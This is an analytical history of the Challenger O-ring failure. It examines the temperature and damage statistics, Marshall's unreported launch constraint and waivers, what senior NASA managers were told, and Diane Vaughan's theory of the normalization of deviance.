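Thiokol had suspected cold as a cause of blow-by since 51-C, which flew in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F. That February, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight. It nevertheless said that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable".

The company then measured how well an O-ring sprang back. Engineers squeezed a ring between two plates by the usual amount and moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as a joint opened at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test.

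The joint had to seal in well under a second, so even the 75°F result suggested that a ring would be too slow if it had to follow the metal unaided. The test did not include gas pressure, which would help push the primary ring into the gap. The results were therefore stronger evidence against relying on the secondary ring than evidence that the primary would fail. Russell sent the results to Marshall in his letter of 9 August, before five of the six waived flights.

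The flight history supported the same conclusion. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights that had returned with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and these temperatures show no obvious pattern. A pattern appears only when the 16 undamaged flights are included, all of which flew at 66°F or above. The University of Waterloo uses the episode in teaching material to show what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

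The Rogers Commission reported field-joint damage, including signs of heat, on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of 20 warmer flights. Inspectors had examined only 19 of the warmer flights, because the 20 include STS-4, which was not examined. The table gives the probability that all four cold flights would have had damage if the damage had been distributed at random among the flights.

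| Flights included | Cold flights with damage | Warmer inspected flights with damage | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 51-G, before the first waived flight | 3 of 3 | 2 of 14 | 1.5% |
| Through 61-B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 19 | 1.3% |
| Through 61-C | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |

The last figure comes from counting combinations. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23 and 35 ways to choose four from the seven damaged ones, and 35 divided by 8,855 is about 0.4 percent, or 1 in 253. Including STS-4 makes little difference to the conclusion, since the probability becomes 0.33 percent if its field joints were undamaged and 0.66 percent if they were damaged.

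Leak-check pressure alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Crews checked the field joints at 200 psi on all four cold flights, but they did the same on 11 warmer flights, and only two of those had field-joint damage. Among these 15 flights, the probability of the pattern arising by chance is still only about 1.1 percent. The dividing line between cold and warm was drawn after the results were known, which makes the evidence from all these probabilities look somewhat stronger than it is. But no flight fell between 63 and 66°F, so moving the line within that gap would not change the probabilities.

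A reviewer could have made most of this case before the first waiver. The damage from 61-C came later and was slight, about 0.004 inches. Mulloy said he learned of it after the readiness review for 51-L and reported it at the L-1 meeting.

The Commission went further, concluding that damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F, but four flights are too few to support that. By the same 5 percent convention, four damaged flights out of four are compatible with a true damage rate as low as 47 percent. Damage also did not necessarily mean a leak, since no field joint had leaked before Challenger's last flight.

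### What a statistical model could have predicted

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk of an actual leak in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, a 1989 article. They fitted regression models to the pre-Challenger flights and found strong evidence that temperature affected O-ring damage. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

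The estimate of 13 percent for 31°F is much less certain than the finding that cold made damage more likely. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the model had to extrapolate 22 degrees below that, and curves that fit the existing data equally well can diverge widely over that range. Estimating the chance that damage would lead to a leak required further assumptions, because there had been no leaks to count.

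The difference between 13 and 2 percent would still have been a strong reason to delay, even without proof that Challenger would fail. By the model's estimate, the Shuttle could well have survived the launch.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the accident partly to NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis. It quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit later commented on a new NASA method for ranking critical items, using the pre-Challenger O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis and probabilistic risk assessment.

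The accident investigation showed why sealing did not depend on temperature alone. NASA's team ran small-scale tests with different initial gaps between the metal surfaces around the ring. With a gap of 0.020 inches, the joint sealed even below 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, which squeezed the ring much harder, it failed to seal at 25°F, was marginal at 40 to 50°F and sealed cleanly at 55°F. A tightly squeezed ring pressed against the walls of its groove, leaving no room for the gas to get behind it and push it into place. The leak check made this worse by moving the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove.

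Mulloy's preflight checks had looked for too little squeeze on the O-rings, not too much, and took no account of out-of-round segments. Challenger's joint leaked where the metal parts had been closest together at assembly.

Investigators disagreed about which factor mattered most. NASA's team thought it was whether gas pressure could reach the front of the ring. A reviewer whose comments appear in the Rogers Commission's published volumes argued for temperature, because every test above 55°F had sealed. The flight record supports the team's view that warmth did not fully protect the joints. On 61-A, one of the six waived flights, gas passed the primary rings of two field joints at 75°F.

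## Checking who was told

Mulloy's superiors could question his reasons for flying only if they knew he had a constraint to waive. NASA's problem-reporting requirements (JSC 08126A, paragraph 3.2d) therefore obliged each project office to inform Level II, the Shuttle program office at Johnson, of any launch constraint. *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, says that Marshall told neither Level II nor Level I about the July 1985 constraint.

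In another chapter, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission found that three officials who took part in the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight did not know of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. They were Jesse Moore at Level I, Arnold Aldrich at Level II, and James Thomas, the deputy director of launch and landing operations at Kennedy.

Few people at Thiokol seem to have known either. Every company official who testified about the constraint denied knowing of it, although Thiokol's letters cited the number of the record that contained it. Brian Russell said he had not realized that this problem, unlike earlier cases of erosion, carried a formal constraint.

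The finding about Moore goes too far in one respect, because he knew about the damage that had led to the constraint. He told the Commission's staff that a review in July 1985 had covered erosion of the primary rings and "some 10 or 12 percent erosion on the secondary". That matches mission 51-B, whose secondary ring lost 0.032 of its 0.280 inches, or 11 percent. Moore did not know that Marshall had since imposed a launch constraint because of this damage.

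### What the readiness reviews covered

Appendix H of the Rogers Commission report, *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, compares the damage from each flight with the briefings that followed. The table shows what Level I heard about the 14 flights that returned with eroded, sooted or heated O-rings.

| Flight | Damage found (depths in inches) | What the Level I readiness review heard |
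|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint eroded 0.053 | Nothing until March 1984 |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Heat on primary rings in both nozzle joints | Nothing until March 1984 |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Field joint eroded 0.040, nozzle joint 0.039 | A detailed account and a case for accepting erosion |
| 41-C, April 1984 | Nozzle joint eroded 0.034, heat in a field joint | Nothing |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field joint eroded 0.028, nozzle joint 0.046 with soot behind the ring | "Allowable" erosion |
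| 51-C, January 1985 | Erosion and blow-by in two field joints, blow-by in both nozzle joints | Two charts on the field joints |
| 51-D, April 1985 | Nozzle joints eroded 0.068 and 0.011 | Nothing |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle joint's primary ring eroded 0.171, secondary 0.032 | The damage and a remedy, with the problem "closed" |
| 51-G, June 1985 | Erosion and blow-by in both nozzle joints | Nothing |
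| 51-F, July 1985 | Heat on a nozzle joint's primary ring | No nozzle O-ring damage |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Nozzle joint eroded 0.064 | Erosion "within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle joint eroded 0.075, blow-by in two field joints | Nozzle erosion within "previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Both nozzle joints eroded, blow-by in one | No anomalies |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Erosion and blow-by in nozzle joints, field joint eroded 0.004 | No anomalies |

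Level I therefore heard about the damage promptly after six of the 14 flights. Some of the gaps arose because a review often took place before the previous Shuttle had flown or before Thiokol had taken its nozzles apart. The booster board for 51-B met on 8 April 1985, four days before 51-D launched, and the Commission found no later readiness review that covered 51-D's damage. 61-C launched three days before the Level I review for Challenger's last flight, and Marshall's boards had met before anyone could inspect 61-C's boosters.

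Booster managers saw a chart of 61-B's nozzle damage on 2 December 1985, so timing does not explain the reports that followed. On 4 December, Mulloy told Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office that the joints had performed "within experience base". On 11 December, Level I heard that there were "No 61-B flight anomalies".

A reviewer who heard only that damage was within experience could not judge whether this was true. On 61-A, a nozzle ring lost 0.075 inches, more than on any earlier flight except 51-B and more than the 0.070-inch maximum that a Level III review in February had projected for that ring. The damage was within experience only if managers counted 51-B, the failure that had led Mulloy to impose the constraint.

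The Commission's accounts of 61-A differ. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Commission wrote that the next Level I review did not cover the flight's O-ring damage, but Appendix H quotes the line in which Mulloy reported the nozzle erosion. That line omits the field joints, where gas had passed two primary O-rings. This was the first field-joint damage since 51-C.

### How the warning about cold was lost

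The briefings on 51-C show how detail disappeared between one level and the next. They began with an urgent message from Mulloy to Lawrence Wear on 31 January 1985, a week after the launch. Mulloy asked that the next readiness review cover every case of O-ring erosion and every sign of gas passing a primary ring.

Thiokol gave Mulloy a detailed analysis on 8 February, and Appendix H reproduces 26 charts from it. The appendix also has 18 charts from the Shuttle Projects Office review on 12 February, one from the center director's board on 14 February, and two from the Level I review on 21 February.

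The analysis covered the blackened grease behind the rings, earlier damage and the predicted limits of erosion. It also included Thiokol's warning about low temperature, which was in the 12 February briefing but was gone by 21 February. Mulloy told Level I that the damage was acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy". Level I therefore heard Thiokol's judgment that the Shuttle could fly, but not its warning about cold.

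Later reviews did not restore it. The readiness review of 21 February was for mission 51-E, which never flew because of payload problems. The next mission to launch, 51-D, had its own reviews, which covered only the preparation of its own hardware.

Marshall's managers may not have meant to hide the warning. NASA had designed the reviews to cover less detail at higher levels, and Thiokol itself had called the condition acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can keep people in it from knowing what others there know.

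Still, the omission mattered a year later. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, the Mission Management Team, the group responsible for the Shuttle in the last two days before launch, discussed a forecast of about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. They considered the effect on water drains, the fire-suppression system and other equipment at the pad, but nobody raised the O-rings. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had never heard that Thiokol linked the damage on 51-C to cold.

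### The review of 2 July 1985

The Level I review for 51-F might seem the right place for Mulloy to have announced the constraint. He reported the damage from 51-B there on 2 July, a week after Thiokol discovered it. He presented the problem as "closed", citing the 200 psi leak check, and for the first time gave reasons for accepting erosion of a secondary ring.

But the constraint record dates from 10 July. If those dates are right, Mulloy can't have omitted the constraint from the 2 July review, because he had not yet imposed it.

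Eight days after Mulloy told Level I that the problem was closed, his project was tracking it as open and serious enough to prevent a launch. Moore had left the review believing that the project had dealt with the problem, and nobody corrected him. The rule required Marshall to notify Level II whether or not a review was due. Marshall could still have reported the constraint at the L-1 meeting for 51-F, which did not launch until 29 July, and Mulloy could have raised it at the Level I reviews for the next five flights.

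The Commission also criticized what Moore was told about the leak check. Nobody told him that crews had already used 200 psi on four nozzle joints and that all four had eroded. Part of this criticism depends on hindsight. Two of the joints were on 51-G, whose nozzles were still assembled on 25 June, so Mulloy may not have known about their erosion a week later. The other two had flown on 51-D in April. If Thiokol took those apart as quickly as it did 51-B's, Marshall would have had the results by about 8 June.

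### What Headquarters knew about the erosion

William Rogers asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-ring problem, and Mulloy answered, "Everyone, sir." He said that everyone knew by the time of Challenger's last flight and that the readiness record would show it.

That record contradicts him. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews, including the certification that Mulloy and Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol signed on 15 January. Mulloy also said he had reported the erosion from 61-C at the L-1 meeting, but according to the Commission, no technical issues came up at that meeting or in its documents.

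His answer was closer to the truth about what Headquarters had known earlier. After the damage on 41-B, the Level I review of March 1984 formally asked Mulloy to examine the sealing of the case and nozzle joints, but he did not have to do so before the next flight. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, followed the request with a directive on 5 April. Wear then asked Thiokol to find the cause of the erosion and decide whether it was acceptable. The work was due by 30 May, but Headquarters did not receive the full answer until August 1985.

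Headquarters also learned of the failure on 51-B almost at once. One of its propulsion engineers was in Utah when Thiokol opened the nozzle joint on 25 June. Three days later, L. Michael Weeks, the Headquarters official who had signed the standing waiver in 1983, received a memo that blamed the failure on the 100 psi leak check and reminded him that Thiokol still had not answered the previous year's request.

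The fullest account came on 19 August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall briefed Headquarters at Level I's request. The meeting was separate from the readiness reviews, and Appendix H reproduces 55 charts from it. Thiokol and Marshall listed the earlier cases of erosion and warned that if the primary ring in a field joint leaked, the secondary might not seal the motor. They called the lack of a good secondary seal there "most critical" and urged measures to reduce joint rotation as soon as possible.

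The same briefing advised NASA to keep flying while engineers worked on a solution. Mulloy then asked to close the action item from 1984.

Headquarters may also have seen evidence that an O-ring could be too slow to follow the moving metal. On the night before Challenger's launch, Roger Boisjoly used a chart he said he had taken unchanged from "the Washington presentation", evidently the August briefing. One point on the chart was that in bench tests a ring had failed to stay in contact with the metal.

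The briefing's conclusions did not identify cold as a cause of the damage, although Russell had sent Marshall the temperature results ten days earlier. The recommendations included more hot and cold tests, but only to improve the erosion model and establish safety margins. Neither the conclusions nor the recommendations mentioned the launch constraint. Headquarters had enough information to know that the joint was dangerous, but not to know that Marshall had formally barred launches because of it and was waiving the constraint before each flight.

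### The constraint on the night before launch

High winds prevented a launch on 27 January 1986. The Mission Management Team then asked participants to name any constraints on launching within 24 hours, and nobody named one for the boosters. Four days earlier, staff who ran Marshall's problem-tracking system had mistakenly recorded the O-ring problem as closed.

In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy and George Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, objected, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. Judson Lovingood, the deputy Shuttle project manager at Marshall, had advised telling Aldrich about the company's concerns, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.

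At about 11:30 p.m., some 15 minutes after the teleconference ended, Mulloy told Aldrich that rough seas might keep the recovery ships from reaching the boosters' parachutes in time. He did not mention the discussion with Thiokol. Weather in the recovery area was one of the launch commit criteria, the limits that NASA checked during a countdown. It was only advisory, but the rules required managers to discuss it if conditions were outside the limit.

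Mulloy told the Commission that the O-ring question was a Level III matter because it violated no launch commit criterion and required no waiver. Yet he and Wear testified that the constraint was still in force for Challenger, so the flight did require a waiver. At least one Marshall document applied the constraint to all O-ring anomalies, which weakens the possible defense that the constraint came from a nozzle joint while that night's argument concerned the field joints.

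Level II thus received a call about an advisory limit on sea conditions but not about the launch constraint on the seals. If Aldrich had known that the constraint was open, he would have had a reason to ask about the O-rings before approving the launch, though it is much less certain that he would have stopped it.

### The safety organization

NASA's safety staff should have been another way for the warning to reach senior managers. The Commission called the safety program silent because no witness in many hours of testimony had mentioned the staff approving or disapproving anything. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and the Mission Management Team did not include one.

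The staff were few, and some worked under the people they were supposed to check. The chief engineer at Headquarters was responsible for safety across NASA and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, whose organization oversaw the development of the hardware. Johnson's safety staff lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

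NASA had also reduced the information that Level II received. Project offices had to report all problems, trends and corrective actions involving flight-critical hardware until 7 March 1983, when Level II limited the requirement to problems with hardware that projects shared or with the physical connections between their parts. Martin Raines, Johnson's safety director, had proposed the change and later explained that it was meant to streamline reporting once NASA considered the Shuttle operational. Weeks approved the standing waiver for the field joint three weeks after the change.

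Marshall issued a monthly list of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 it did not send the list to Level II management or to Johnson's safety office. The only copy sent to Johnson went to an engineer in the flight control division. A contractor at Johnson received statistics on the number and status of problems, but no descriptions of them.

An October 1981 letter might have required Marshall to report O-ring damage to Level II as a flight anomaly. But its sample form applied to the Shuttle's test flights, and managers could have thought that the 1983 change replaced the letter. The Commission found little agreement on which reporting rules applied to which problem. Paragraph 3.2d explicitly covered launch constraints, so this confusion did not affect them.

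More staff might have noticed the pattern of damage across flights, which nobody at Marshall had analyzed as a trend. But understaffing does not fully explain why knowledge of the constraint stayed at Marshall. The center's quality organization already had the problem in its tracking system. It mainly lacked independence from the engineering directorate and a reliable route to Level II.

### Communication or technical judgment

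The Rogers Commission concluded that communication failures had undermined the launch decision, and that the decision-makers would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, complains that this view has dominated later writing about Challenger, and that journalists and academics have mostly added analysis to confirm it.

The House Committee on Science and Technology reached a different conclusion in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986), which drew on ten hearings and the Commission's evidence. The committee agreed that Marshall should have reported Thiokol's concerns on the eve of the launch, but it described the fundamental problem as "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

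The committee mainly argued that information about the joint had already reached every level of Shuttle management. It found that the August briefing alone should have led to immediate and concentrated work on the design. Middle managers had filtered what they passed up, but the committee found no evidence that they had suppressed anything they considered significant. It also found no evidence that telling senior managers about the teleconference would have changed the outcome.

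The Commission and the committee differed partly in emphasis. The Commission also criticized the engineering judgments behind the decision to keep flying, and the committee also found failures in reporting. The committee wrote that Reinartz may have violated NASA policy by not telling Moore about the teleconference. It also complained that managers struggled to identify what mattered because they received so much information with so little indication of its importance.

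The House committee better explains why NASA kept flying with eroded seals. Headquarters had seen much of the evidence by August 1985 and still accepted advice to continue. Adding the word "constraint" to that month's briefing might not have changed the decision.

The Commission's explanation fits the constraint itself and the warning about cold better, because senior managers were told about neither. There is also some evidence that a fuller account of the teleconference could have mattered. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known how widely Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But he said so after the accident, when it was easier to claim, and he was not in the chain of officials who approved launches.

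The House committee also found that NASA's levels of management did not agree on what a launch constraint was or how to impose and waive one. Managers had often waived constraints after developing a reason to accept a problem instead of correcting it, and that reason was not always technically sound. The committee recommended clear criteria for waivers, based on rigorous analysis or tests, and said that the program manager should understand and accept the reasons for each one. Aldrich, who held that position, had not known that the O-ring constraint existed.

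## Why repeated waivers looked acceptable: Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who knew about the O-ring damage agreed, launch after launch, that the Shuttle could fly with it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that this was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. In her view, they followed NASA's procedures and, in doing so, gradually came to accept a joint that did not work as designed.

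Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own expected performance as acceptable. "Deviance" here refers both to the rings, which deviated from their design when they burned, and to NASA's decisions to keep flying with burned rings, which looked deviant to outsiders. In *Theorizing disaster*, her account of how she reached these conclusions, Vaughan (2004) argues that flying with known flaws seemed normal to the people who decided to do it, and that they saw it as deviant only after the accident.

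Vaughan had unusually good evidence for a study of this kind. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents from the investigation and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified before the Rogers Commission.

### How damage became an acceptable risk

Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found the same five steps recurring:

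1. Inspectors find a signal of possible danger, such as a burned ring.
2. Managers officially acknowledge that the risk has increased.
3. Engineers analyze the evidence.
4. Managers formally accept the risk, usually with a numerical limit.
5. The Shuttle flies and returns safely, and the limit becomes a precedent for the next decision.

The damage from mission 41-B, which flew in February 1984, went through all five steps. According to the Rogers Commission, inspectors found a charred patch about an inch long and 0.03 to 0.05 inches deep on a primary ring in one of the field joints. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall gave the damage a tracking number, which it had not done for the erosion on the second Shuttle flight. Marshall's staff also recorded that no remedial action was required.

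Thiokol then told Marshall that recent tests showed the secondary ring would stay in place. But on 29 February Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, wrote to George Hardy that Thiokol had not shown whether a ring could still seal after losing 0.065 inches, and that Leon Ray disputed the company's figures for joint rotation. Coates called Thiokol's plans for resolving the problem "very weak".

Eight days later Thiokol answered the first of these objections by citing its predicted maximum erosion and the test in which a ring had sealed with slightly more rubber missing than that. Marshall's staff wrote in the tracking record that later flights might have some erosion, but that this was "not a constraint to future launches". Headquarters accepted the risk on 30 March, and 41-C launched a week later and returned safely, with new damage to its seals.

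The decision on 41-C served as a precedent the following February, when Headquarters reviewed the damage from 51-C. On 41-C, managers had accepted that a jet of gas might burn a ring. The damage on 51-C was of a different kind, because gas had passed the primary rings of two field joints and heated a secondary ring. In the one-page chart for the review, managers still called it an "acceptable risk" and cited the 41-C readiness review. The chart is some of the best evidence for Vaughan's account, because managers wrote it before the accident and used one acceptance to support another.

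Lawrence Mulloy came close to describing the pattern himself. Commission member Robert Hotz suggested to him that as the program saw more erosion, its criteria for flight had gone up too. Mulloy asked whether Hotz meant the case in which the primary O-ring had not sealed, and then agreed.

### Why nobody reversed the pattern

Vaughan argued that these repeated decisions created a shared belief that the joint was safe enough, a process she called the "production of culture." She thought the belief persisted because the "culture of production" led people to keep making the same compromise and structural secrecy kept others from stopping them.

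The culture of production is a set of assumptions about cost, schedule and authority that engineers bring to their work. Their training and earlier jobs teach them to expect limited money, to compromise, and to accept rules and hierarchy. The White House and Congress reinforced these assumptions at NASA by cutting the Shuttle's budget and judging its success by efficiency. On this account, nobody had to order engineers to put the schedule ahead of safety, because trading one off against the other was an ordinary part of their job.

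NASA's choice of Thiokol in 1973 fits this description. The Rogers Commission reported that NASA's evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design, development and verification. Thiokol won mainly on cost, and the selection officials judged its technical weaknesses "readily correctable".

A manager on the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the reusable boosters sank, which was expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. He was speaking six years after the accident, but the remark reflects so badly on him that it is hard to dismiss as an excuse. The booster's chief engineer told her that a redesign needed a strong reason, because it took money and time, and that nobody had been saying the vehicle was totally unsafe. Engineers who doubted the joint therefore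 had to show that it was dangerous to supporters who could cite the last flight as evidence that it was safe.

Structural secrecy includes the loss of detail between levels of review, where a day's argument shrank to two pages and ten minutes. But Vaughan was just as interested in how people interpreted the damage they did know about. She described the signals as mixed, weak or routine, and the flight record has examples of each:

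- Mixed: after damage on three flights in a row in 1984, the next two came back with clean joints.
- Weak: Thiokol linked the blow-by on 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which seemed unlikely to recur.
- Routine: eight of the nine flights between 51-C and Challenger's last returned with burned, sooted or heated rings.

Independent safety bodies outside NASA did not correct this interpretation. They inspected infrequently and learned of a problem only if NASA's own engineers had already called it serious.

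### Whether the waivers followed the rules

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. In a theory published in 1983, she had argued that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, that their structure gives them opportunities, and that regulators fail to deter them. NASA looked like a good example because the Rogers Commission had reported rule violations by the booster managers. She picked the three most controversial violations for close study. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that the managers' actions had complied with NASA's rules, and she abandoned her hypothesis.

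Vaughan explains the waivers of the launch constraint in the same way. Watching video of the hearings, she noticed that commissioners used "waive" to mean roughly "ignore". At NASA, she found, a waiver was a document, signed after an extra review, that recorded a permitted exception to a rule. A constraint ensured that this review took place and was not meant to halt flights. On this reading, Mulloy was following procedure when he issued his six waivers.

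Vaughan was right that a launch constraint did not require engineers to fix the fault before the Shuttle could fly again. A Marshall letter of September 1980, which the Rogers Commission quoted, allowed a flight to proceed without a fix if there was "sufficient rationale", such as a different configuration, to conclude that the problem would not occur on that flight.

Yet an extra review alone could not meet that condition. Mulloy considered whether the latest damage was within the program's experience, which addressed only whether the damage would be tolerable if it happened. Only one of his reasons, the 200 psi leak check, was directed at preventing a repeat, and it addressed just one fault, a primary ring that had never been able to seal. Vaughan's description of a constraint leaves out this condition, although it is what made a constraint stricter than an ordinary discussion of risk.

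Marshall had treated the field joint in a similar way in March 1984. Under the letter, erosion in such a critical joint was a constraint unless engineers could conclude that it would not recur. Marshall's staff wrote that it might recur, yet exempted it in the same entry. The entry meets the requirement only if "the problem" in the letter means a leak rather than erosion. With the problem defined that way, managers could expect an O-ring to erode and still consider the rule satisfied.

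This supports Vaughan's larger argument that people can sincerely follow a rule after its practical meaning has changed. But it weakens her statement that "rules were not violated", as does Marshall's failure to report the constraint to Level II. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in the briefing documents for any readiness review. If a constraint was meant to secure extra attention at those reviews, the documents should have mentioned it. Challenger's last flight also had no recorded waiver.

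The Commission's printed findings were also milder than the questioning Vaughan watched. In them, the Commission called the run of six waivers "strange" and said that the tracking system had failed. The rule it specifically said Marshall had broken was the duty to report the constraint, and Vaughan's point about the meaning of "waiver" does not rebut that finding.

Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problems is even harder to describe as rule-following. The company sent it to Marshall in December 1985, while its engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request with 17 supporting reasons, testified that this was not the normal way to close a problem. He understood that James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering, wanted old entries closed. When William Rogers asked why he would close this one, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to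 do it." Another commissioner suggested that somebody did not want to be bothered to review the problem before every flight.

Russell's answer fits what Vaughan wrote about engineers deferring to authority. It also shows that he knew the normal rule for closure and proposed an exception for administrative reasons. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear said they rejected the request because the problem was unresolved, so not everyone accepted the practice of closing unfinished work.

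### Three explanations of the same decisions

Vaughan developed her account against the view that NASA's managers knew the joint was dangerous and flew anyway to keep to the schedule. She calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation, and *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes it as a model that traces business misconduct to the calculations of individual decision-makers. Failed communication is a separate explanation, in which managers could have been honest but uninformed.

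| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing wrongdoing under schedule pressure | Managers privately judged the joint unsafe while certifying it, or hid the damage | Mulloy asked for a full history of the damage in January 1985 and imposed the constraint himself, but Marshall did not report the constraint to Level II |
| Failed communication | People with fuller information made different judgments | Headquarters saw detailed evidence in August 1985 and let flights continue, but its senior officials never heard about the constraint or the warning about cold |
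| Conformity to a standard that had moved | Engineers and managers agreed, gave written reasons and relied on earlier acceptances | Headquarters accepted the damage from 51-C with a reference to the 41-C review, and engineers who later opposed Challenger's launch had prepared the risk assessments |

Conformity best explains the six waivers. Managers did not need to overrule the engineers, because the engineers' own charts supported flying. Failed communication helps explain why no one higher up questioned the waivers, but it cannot explain why people who knew the joint well accepted the damage.

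The program's many delays also count against the idea that managers would fly whatever the risk. Challenger's last launch slipped three times and the one before it seven times, and Vaughan reports that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once obtained a two-month delay. People at NASA stopped for problems they recognized as dangerous, but by 1985 many of them no longer saw O-ring erosion as one.

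Still, the documents cannot fully distinguish a manager who knew the risk was too high from one who had persuaded himself it was acceptable, since either could have written "within experience base". Testimony helps only a little, because everyone who gave it knew how the flight had ended. Vaughan points out that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference before the launch, but the Commission took testimony from only the seven who had opposed launching. The hearings therefore made engineers look more united against managers than they had been. But Vaughan interviewed the five key NASA managers in 1992, by which time they had good reason to prefer an account of an honest mistake.

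### The engineers who objected in 1985

Several Thiokol engineers put their fears in writing in 1985, while Mulloy was waiving the constraint. These warnings need explaining if engineers and managers shared a standard that had changed.

Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, on 31 July, two days after the first waived flight. In the memo, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*, he called the company's policy of flying without fear of failure while it studied possible designs a "mistakenly accepted position". He thought the failure on 51-B had drastically changed the situation, and he feared that NASA would lose a flight and the launch pad with it. He said that an unofficial team set up on 19 July to solve the problem was "essentially nonexistent", and he asked for a full-time one with real authority. His manager, Jack Kapp, signed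 the memo in agreement.

The memo warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that readers at NASA would not have found this as alarming as the Commission did. Catastrophe was one of the official categories for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 Shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. The word had lost its force through constant use. Vaughan found that engineers used euphemisms such as "a bad day" when they wanted to alarm each other.

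Her argument may explain why the word did not frighten people who dealt with the categories every day, but it does not account for the rest of the memo. Boisjoly told a vice president at his own company of his "honest and very real fear", which is not the language of a tracking system. But he asked for a team and did not ask Thiokol to stop flights. Even an engineer this worried proposed to solve the problem while the Shuttle kept flying, as Vaughan's theory would predict.

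Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures design, made a more modest proposal on 22 August. He wrote that the seal problem had "lately become acute" and recommended the thickest possible shims and slightly larger O-rings, which in his example would nearly double the squeeze on the ring. He told the Rogers Commission that larger rings would have overfilled the grooves of the joints Thiokol closed at its factory when those joints were heated. Using them only in the field joints raised the worry that quality inspectors might confuse two rings of almost the same size. His plan might not have saved Challenger anyway, since tests after the accident showed that a tightly squeezed ring could seal worse in the cold.

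Lund had announced a task force two days before Thompson's memo, but its members soon complained that the company was obstructing them. On 1 October, two days before the third waived flight, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report to his superior Allan McDonald with the word "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work and that they were producing more written instructions than engineering data. "This is a red flag," he added. Three days later, Boisjoly wrote that even NASA thought the company was blocking the team. Kingsbury had told Mulloy in September that the seals needed priority attention, but in December, according to Russell, Kingsbury wanted the same problem listed as closed.

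Ebeling went further than Boisjoly and told other members of the task force that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

This is difficult to reconcile with the agreement Vaughan describes. She writes that before the teleconference both Boisjoly and Leon Ray considered the boosters an acceptable risk. Ebeling evidently did not by late 1985, if his testimony is accurate. The record supports a narrower claim. The official position remained that the Shuttle could fly, and engineers who had stopped believing it did not formally challenge it before January 1986. An official position can last despite considerable private doubt, especially when engineers usually express that doubt by asking for more staff.

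Vaughan also accuses the Rogers Commission of misrepresenting Ray's 1977 study. She points out that Ray had called "no change" to the design unacceptable, not the design itself. But the Commission quoted him correctly in its chapter on the joint's history, though it said more loosely in the introduction that engineers had found the design unacceptable. Her stronger point is that Ray later joined a team that carried out the changes he had listed. His dispute with Thiokol over joint rotation still continued, as Coates's 1984 memo shows.

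### Culture and power

Before publication, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. She reports that only Boisjoly rejected its interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. She accepts that her explanation is deterministic, and defends it by pointing out that different people kept making the same decisions. Mulloy, for instance, took over the booster project a year after the first erosion. Vaughan concluded that replacing individuals would not prevent another accident, and she later saw the same causes in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia.

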